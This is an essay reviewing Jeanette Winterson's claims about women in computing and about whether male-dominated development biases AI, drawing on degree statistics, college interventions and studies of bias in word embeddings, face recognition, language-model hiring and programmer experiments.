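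Sarah Richardson and her colleagues at Harvard could not reproduce the graduation figures from the published data. Stoet and Geary then issued a long correction explaining how they had calculated them. They had divided the percentage of female graduates who chose these subjects by the sum of that percentage and the equivalent percentage for men, rather than using women's share of graduates in these subjects.

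If a country has 20,000 female and 10,000 male graduates, and 20% of the women and 30% of the men take technical degrees, women earn 4,000 of the 7,000 technical degrees, or 57%. Stoet and Geary's formula gives 20 ÷ (20 + 30), or 40%. This is a reasonable measure of how strongly each sex leans towards technology, but readers of the original article would have taken it for women's actual share of the degrees. In a 2020 comment, Richardson and her colleagues also showed that the paradox depended on the choice of equality index.

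The correction weakens the study but does not refute it. Women in some unequal countries do take up computing in large numbers. Frieze and Quesenberry put women's share of computing students in Saudi Arabia at 59%. That figure fits the paradox, but it also counts against the idea that women everywhere find computers dull. A comparison of countries also cannot separate the effect of women's freedom to choose from the effects of everything else that differs between countries such as Finland and Algeria.

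The American fall is useful evidence because it happened within one country. Women's share of computing degrees dropped from 37.1% in 1984 to 17.6% in 2008, far too fast for any inborn difference to have changed. Anyone who considers the low figure simply natural has to explain why the share was once so much higher.

Women's interests may still have mattered. Women interested in science found it easier in those years to enter medicine and other professions, so their share of computing could have changed even if computing itself and their average preferences had not. The history also does not show that women would take half of computing degrees if every barrier vanished, since they took little more than a third even at the peak.

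El Hout, Garr Schultz and Cheryan (2021), replying to Stewart-Williams and Halsey, argue that people's preferences for such subjects are malleable. They blame "masculine defaults", standards that seem neutral but reward behaviour associated with men. The Cannon and Perry profile is an example. If women care more about people on average, and employers say that programmers dislike people, women will lose interest in programming, and this will show up in surveys as a preference. Programming need not be solitary, as the teamwork on ENIAC showed.

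### What two colleges changed

Winterson offers solutions "based on changes that have actually achieved results", according to Fantasy Literature's reviewer, who does not name the changes. The standard American examples of such changes are at Carnegie Mellon and Harvey Mudd College. Slotter (2023) uses both as success stories in *Advancing Gender Equity in Undergraduate Computer Science Education*, a paper about the lack of progress nationally.

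Margolis and Fisher found that women made up only 7% of new computer science students at Carnegie Mellon in 1995. The university began running summer schools that taught high-school teachers the programming language C++ and ways to interest girls in computer science. No girls from those teachers' schools had applied in 1995, but four years later girls from those schools made up 18% of female applicants, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Women in Computer Science 1/2*. Many told Lenore Blum, a mathematician who had just joined the faculty, that applying was a shot in the dark and that a teacher had encouraged them.

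Carnegie Mellon admits students directly to a subject, so the computing school could also change its admissions criteria. It broadened them without, in Blum's view, lowering its standards. By the early 2000s women made up 40% of the students, and almost all of them finished, according to Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Women in Computer Science 2/2*.

The gain seems to have been interrupted. Computing at School reports that women took only 21% of the university's computing degrees in 2016, although they made up nearly half of that year's new students. Most of the 2016 graduates would have started in 2012, so either many women dropped out or, more probably, women's share of the intake had fallen well below 40% by then. It had recovered by 2014, when women again made up 40% of the new class, according to Frieze and Quesenberry in *Change culture, not curriculum, to get more women into computer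 science*.

Harvey Mudd, a small science and engineering college in California, started from a similar position. When the computer scientist Maria Klawe became president in 2006, women were fewer than 15% of its computing students. In 2016 they were 55%. (Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Cracking the Code* puts the starting figure at about 10%.) The college separated beginners from students who had programmed for years, and rebuilt the first course around the simpler language Python and problems from science. It also took first-year women to the Grace Hopper Celebration, a large conference for women in computing, and offered them summer research work. Klawe found it harder to make women feel valued at the college than to recruit them.

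Frieze and Quesenberry, who both work at Carnegie Mellon, want departments to change their culture and leave the curriculum alone, but Harvey Mudd changed both. Each college made several changes in the same few years, so nobody can say how much any one of them contributed.

A famous university can raise its share of women in computing by attracting women who would otherwise have studied it elsewhere, which adds nothing to the national total. This is less of a concern at Harvey Mudd, because its students usually choose a subject after they arrive. But they have all already chosen a college of science and engineering, so its results show that teaching and atmosphere have a powerful effect on women who like technical work, but are weak evidence about other women.

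In Scientific American's *Computer Punch Cards, Coding Pipeline Problems, and the Future of Women*, Carla Brodley argues that to change the national figures, colleges would have to reach people who never had the chance to try computing at school. She founded a centre for that purpose.

### "Teach them to code"

In 2019, two years before *12 Bytes*, Winterson warned in Publishers Weekly's *Just Biology* that women were not going into machine learning or taking computing degrees, though the number of women taking such degrees in America rose 15% that year. Her remedy was, "If you have daughters, teach them to code." *The Times* ran the same advice that August under the headline "Girls must code to curb power of sexbot geeks, author says". According to Reviewsphere, she urged her audience at the Edinburgh book festival to educate their daughters so that men alone would not decide the future.

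The headline set off a discussion on Mumsnet, a British forum for parents, in the thread *Jeanette Winterson on why women should code* (2019). Several of the women who replied wrote software for a living, and they liked her aim more than her method. One had earned good money over twenty years in the job but hadn't gained much power. Another said women needed to be in the meetings where people decide what a system should do, because those decisions come before the coding.

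Hicks similarly doubts that schemes to teach girls to code achieve much while women have less power everywhere else. A Facebook employee's analysis found that colleagues rejected women's code 35% more often than men's. The company replied that the cause was rank, not sex. Miltner is unimpressed by this answer because Facebook also admitted that it had too few senior women.

One Mumsnet poster predicted that machines would soon do much of the coding, and another disagreed. Seven years later, AI writes much of the code at the leading laboratories. A girl who was 12 at the time of Winterson's advice is now 19, and being able to turn someone else's instructions into working code is worth much less to her than her parents had reason to expect.

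A woman still needs to understand programs to judge what an AI system has written, and learning to write them is a good way to gain that understanding. But Winterson wanted women to have a say in what machines do, and the woman who asked for a place in the early meetings gave better advice for achieving that. She had just told her employer that its new service must handle name changes when women marry. An AI system could write that code in moments, but somebody has to think to ask for it first.

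## Does male-dominated development make AI biased? The argument and the evidence, 2017 to 2026

In November 2021 a radio interviewer asked Winterson what happens to people's relationships when computers manage them. She answered that the question is "who's done the programming?" In the version printed in Marketplace's *What is artificial intelligence doing to human relationships?* (2021), her next sentence is about the data. She said a machine looks neutral once it has its data sets, but it is "only as good as the stuff that's going in".

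Winterson blames male programmers and male records for the bias, and she sees a further problem in people trusting the result because it comes from a machine. She does not say how much of the harm comes from the programmers and how much from the records. She also sees some use in the bias, because it magnifies prejudices until people cannot miss them.

The computer scientist Wendy Hall had made a similar case in The Conversation in 2017, while she was co-chairing the British government's review of AI. She wrote that learning algorithms pick up whatever bias is in their data, and that their designers can easily add more without meaning to. She quoted the computing pioneer Karen Spärck Jones, who thought computing "too important to be left to men".

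Hall also believes that men and women differ in how they think and what interests them, and that a mixed profession would therefore notice more problems and try more solutions. Winterson can't use that argument, because she said in her 2018 lecture that women's brains are not wired differently. On her view, if women would build different machines, it must be because they have lived different lives.

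Men build most AI. According to Keane, Winterson says that 80% of AI engineers are men, and later counts are similar. The Berlin think tank Interface examined the profiles of nearly 1.6 million AI professionals for *AI's Missing Link* (2024) and found that 22% were women. *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), by the World Economic Forum and LinkedIn, reports that women make up 29.4% of LinkedIn users who list AI engineering skills, up from 23.5% in 2018. Many people list such skills without ever building a model, so the 22% figure is probably more accurate for developers.

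### What a different programmer could change

Suppose a company's records cover 800 men and 200 women who applied for similar jobs with similar qualifications. It hired 160 of the men (20%) and 20 of the women (10%). A model that fits these records well will give a new male applicant a 20% chance of being hired and an equally qualified woman a 10% chance. The programmer's sex makes no difference, because the model's task is to predict whom this company would have hired, and those are the correct predictions.

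That is data bias, but the team still has a lot to decide. If it tells the company to interview everyone who scores above 15%, all the men get an interview and none of the women do, which turns a two-to-one gap in the records into total exclusion. The team could instead have the model predict how well people do the job. That is a better target but a harder one, since the company only knows how the 180 people it hired performed. The team could also compare the scores of equally qualified men and women, and refuse to release the model if they differ.

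Deleting the column marked "sex" from the data is not enough to prevent gender bias, as Amazon found with a hiring tool. Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in October 2018 that a team in Edinburgh had started work in 2014 on software that gave job applicants one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had noticed that the software marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers neutralised those terms but could not be sure the software would not penalise women based on others. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017, and said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

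The bias came from the résumés, and a company with a mostly male technical staff found it and abandoned the project, though people often cite this case as an example of what male engineers do. Winterson could fairly reply that somebody chose to model a good applicant on ten years of Amazon's own applicants, and that a different team might have foreseen the problem.

### Words and faces, 2017 and 2018

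The clearest early evidence of data bias came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words that turn up in similar company have similar lists. In *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan tested embeddings that other researchers had made from 840 billion words of web text. For any word *w*, they calculated:

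association(*w*) = average similarity of *w* to one set of words − average similarity of *w* to another set

Men's names were much closer to career words such as "salary", and women's names to family words such as "wedding". The gap was 1.81 standard deviations, although nobody had written a rule about women. The researchers also measured how close the names of 50 occupations were to female words, and compared this with the percentage of women in each job in the United States. The correlation was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match.

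So the embeddings were largely accurate about the labour market, and that accuracy makes them dangerous in a hiring system. Most nurses are women, but that is no reason to rank a woman lower for an engineering job.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is better evidence for Winterson's argument. They tested commercial systems that guess a person's sex, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++, on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM, while the highest for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%.

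An ordinary test would not have revealed this. Two of the standard collections of test faces were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned. If darker-skinned women make up 5% of a test and the system gets 35% of them wrong, they add less than two percentage points to the overall error, so the product can still look accurate enough to sell. Buolamwini, who is Black, began working on the subject after face-detection software failed to find her face until she put on a white mask. That experience led her to a test that the companies had either not run or not acted on.

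Within a year all three companies had released new versions, and Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that error rates on darker-skinned women had dropped to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. The companies could not have changed who worked for them that quickly. They improved their products because they had been publicly embarrassed, though by the work of two women outside the product teams.

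### Language models that prefer women's résumés

In hiring tests, the language models behind today's chatbots mostly favor women over men. This is evidence against the idea that men's dominance of the industry simply produces machines biased against women.

David Rozado gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, across 70 occupations (*Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, 2025). He submitted each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so that neither sex could benefit from better CVs. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women. They also picked the CV listed first 63.5% of the time, a larger effect than gender's.

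In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, while Black men scored lower. The researchers estimated that these differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates, again in favour of women, when they added realistic details such as a company's description of its culture. Instructions not to discriminate had worked in simpler tests but failed when these details were added.

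Not every test has had this result. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Caliskan matched résumés to job descriptions using embedding models, which are related to chatbots but not built for conversation. Women's names had the advantage in only 11.1% of their comparisons.

Language models also still reproduce the old stereotypes. In *Age and Gender Distortion in Online Media and Large Language Models* (2025), Douglas Guilbeault, Solène Delecourt and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations, changing only the name. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them about a year less experience. It also rated older male applicants highest.

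These findings are easier to reconcile than they look. Rozado and An fixed the qualifications and changed the name, so they measured what a model does with a woman's name on a finished CV. Guilbeault's team gave the model a name and let it invent the qualifications. A model could write nine years of experience for John and eight for Anna, and still choose Anna when both have nine. An employer who asked it to draft the CVs and then rank them might see either effect win. (The high ratings for older men are a real disagreement with the other studies, and may come from the different mix of ages and the different task.)

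A likely reason for the split is that companies train these models in two stages. The models first learn from an enormous body of text, including its stereotypes. The companies then train them further on examples of good and bad answers, and discriminating against women is a well-known bad answer. This second stage may have overcorrected in hiring without changing the stereotyped responses that nobody thought to test. None of the résumé studies proves this, because outsiders can't rerun the training with one stage removed.

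Gender bias can vary between different companies' language models. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took case notes on 617 older people, swapped the sexes, and had language models summarise both versions (*Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, 2025). Google's Gemma described men's health problems more bluntly and played down women's, which could matter when a council decides who gets help. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Men dominate the technical staff of both companies, so something more specific than male dominance must explain the difference between the models.

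All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors may have different biases. But the hiring bias counts against the simplest version of Winterson's argument, because mostly male companies produced models that favour women. Design bias is real, but the builders' sex is a poor guide to whether it will favour men or women.

### An experiment on the programmers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, tested the causal step directly. They gave the same task to about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29% of them women. Most were on a university training course and the rest were freelancers. Each had to write a program that predicted people's mathematics test scores from the sort of facts found on a job application, then apply it to 20,000 people who were not in the data used to build it. The researchers knew everyone's real score, so they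 could measure the errors exactly.

They divided the engineers at random into four groups:

- The first got training data with a realistic flaw, in that the people in it were not a fair sample of the population. An employer has the same problem when it knows only how the people it hired turned out.
- The second got data without the flaw.
- The third got the flawed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased.
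- The fourth got the flawed data, the reminder and a short, plain guide to correcting for such samples.

The researchers also fed each program pairs of people who were identical except for their sex, and compared the predictions.

Most of the bias came from the flawed data. A third of the benefit of good data came from engineers working harder when they had it. Reminders made the programs more accurate but did little to reduce bias. The guide worked for engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder.

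On the question Winterson raises, Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women wrote less biased code than men. They also found no evidence of less biased code from members of ethnic minorities, or from engineers who did well on a psychological test of unconscious bias about gender and careers.

They did find a different argument for mixed teams. Programs written by different men tended to make the same mistakes, while a man's program and a woman's made different ones, so averaging across the sexes gave better predictions. If two programs are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is *r*, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + *r*)/2. To illustrate with values that aren't from the study, averaging removes a tenth of the variance when *r* = 0.8 and half when *r* = 0. This improves accuracy but not necessarily fairness, because if both programs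 underrate women by five points, their average does too.

The result counts against Winterson's argument but tests only part of it. About 115 women, spread over four groups, are too few to rule out a small difference. More importantly, the researchers had already decided what the program should predict, which data to use and how to judge success. The engineers could not object to the target or argue that the product should not exist, and differences in life experience might matter most in those decisions. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on such decisions since.

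The nearest evidence comes from medicine. For *Who Do We Invent For?* (2021), Rembrandt Koning, Sampsa Samila and John-Paul Ferguson studied American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. They found that all-female teams were 35% more likely than all-male teams to work on women's health. But inventors often choose their own problems, which employees seldom do, and the women may have sought out that field. Still, the finding suggests that having more women in AI would be more likely to change what people build than to change the bias in any one program.

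### Sex robots and the end of gender

Winterson's best example of sexist design is also about what people choose to build. In a passage of "Hot for a Bot" that Devanny quotes, she objects that companies market sex robots as "Alternatives to women". The Harmony doll comes with 42 options for nipple colour, Stubbings reports, and other dolls simulate resistance so that the owner can act out a rape. Winterson allows that such robots might make the sex trade safer or keep some otherwise happy couples together. She objects to who gets the money and the power, and to the kind of woman being sold, one who cannot refuse. She told Marketplace that the machines were "femalettes, 1950s-style".

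This bias comes from the product's purpose, so it can arise without a skewed data set. Hiring women might not remove it. About 95% of the industry caters to men, according to Keane. A female engineer at one of these companies would have to build what the customers order or find another job. Winterson partly admits this in a daydream, quoted by Thomas-Corr, in which the "feminista techies" who reprogram the dolls are secret saboteurs rather than employees.

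In "Fuck the Binary" Winterson hopes instead that AI could loosen the division into male and female. Another essay, "My Bear Can Talk", gives some of the reasoning. People already love things that have no human body, beginning with the teddy bear, and much of modern life does not depend on bodies. A mind without a body does not need a sex, and people who lived among such minds might come to see their own categories as less fixed.

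Devanny compares the two essays and calls Winterson's AI both radical and regressive. It could free people from gender, yet in the novels it repeatedly takes the form of a compliant woman. Devanny writes of "the inevitable perpetuation of female subjugation", which fits the novels better than the essays, since the warning in "Fuck the Binary" is conditional and opens with the word "Unless".

The experiments also give some reason to doubt the hope that a machine without a body would escape gender. Chatbots have no bodies, but they learned gender from what people wrote, and a woman's name on a CV still changes what they do.

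### Critics, and what she has said since

Thomas-Corr supported her charge of hype in 2021 by arguing that the smartest computers could do only a few narrow tasks. She added that most credible commentators thought artificial general intelligence, a machine with a human range of abilities, was decades away if it was possible at all. Her objection has become outdated faster than the book, because a single model can now hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

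In October 2025, Keane still called the machines "quite dumb" and said that AI engineers had failed the Turing test. Earlier that year, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges who chatted with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time.

Keane is more persuasive about politics. He notices that Winterson sometimes calls AI tools neutral and says only their use matters, which is hard to reconcile with her claim that prejudice enters them while people are making them. He also thinks she neglects who decides what AI is for and who benefits. That omission weakens her remedy, since a company can hire many more women and still leave those decisions to the same few executives.

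Patrick Allington, writing in the Sydney Review of Books, thinks Winterson chooses to be optimistic rather than being led there by the evidence. She wants cooperation to replace competition, and he asks how anyone would bring that about. He would like to believe her, but calls it "a very big ask".

Winterson has continued to talk about AI since 2021, but seldom about women's part in making it. Penguin advertises a new chapter in the later edition of *12 Bytes* without naming its subject. In The Irish Times' *I am not afraid of technology I am afraid of humans* (2023), she describes AI as a "nonbiological life form" that will work alongside people. She spoke about people's knack for connecting unrelated things at UNSW's *The Art & Science of AI*, a public event with the AI researcher Toby Walsh.

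Winterson (2025), in *A writer's viewpoint OpenAI's short story is beautiful*, published in The Guardian that March, explains why she prefers to call AI "alternative" intelligence. She argues that human thinking is heading for extinction, so people need something other than human. She also tells the "tech bros" to pay the artists whose work they train on. In *12 Bytes* she complained that men had written most of the training data, but here she objects that companies take it without paying.

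Lovelace returns in *One Aladdin Two Lamps* (2025), Winterson's mixture of memoir, polemic and tales from the *One Thousand and One Nights*. Lawford (2025), in *Jeanette Winterson's thousand and one yawns*, says that Lovelace and Turing appear as questing heroes, and finds the book's politics banal and its interruptions maddening. Woodward, in a review also titled *One Aladdin Two Lamps*, liked the book much more and read it as a defence of storytelling against the tech bros. Neither reviewer mentions the argument that male developers make AI biased.

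Winterson still writes about the erasure of women. In *HOPE*, a post on her Substack newsletter dated 29 November, Winterson (2026) is angry that women in Afghanistan are to lose their names and be known only as somebody's daughter, wife or sister. The post does not mention AI, but she argues in it that the way people live is not a law like gravity and that they can change it. She said almost the same thing to Marketplace five years earlier when discussing machines.
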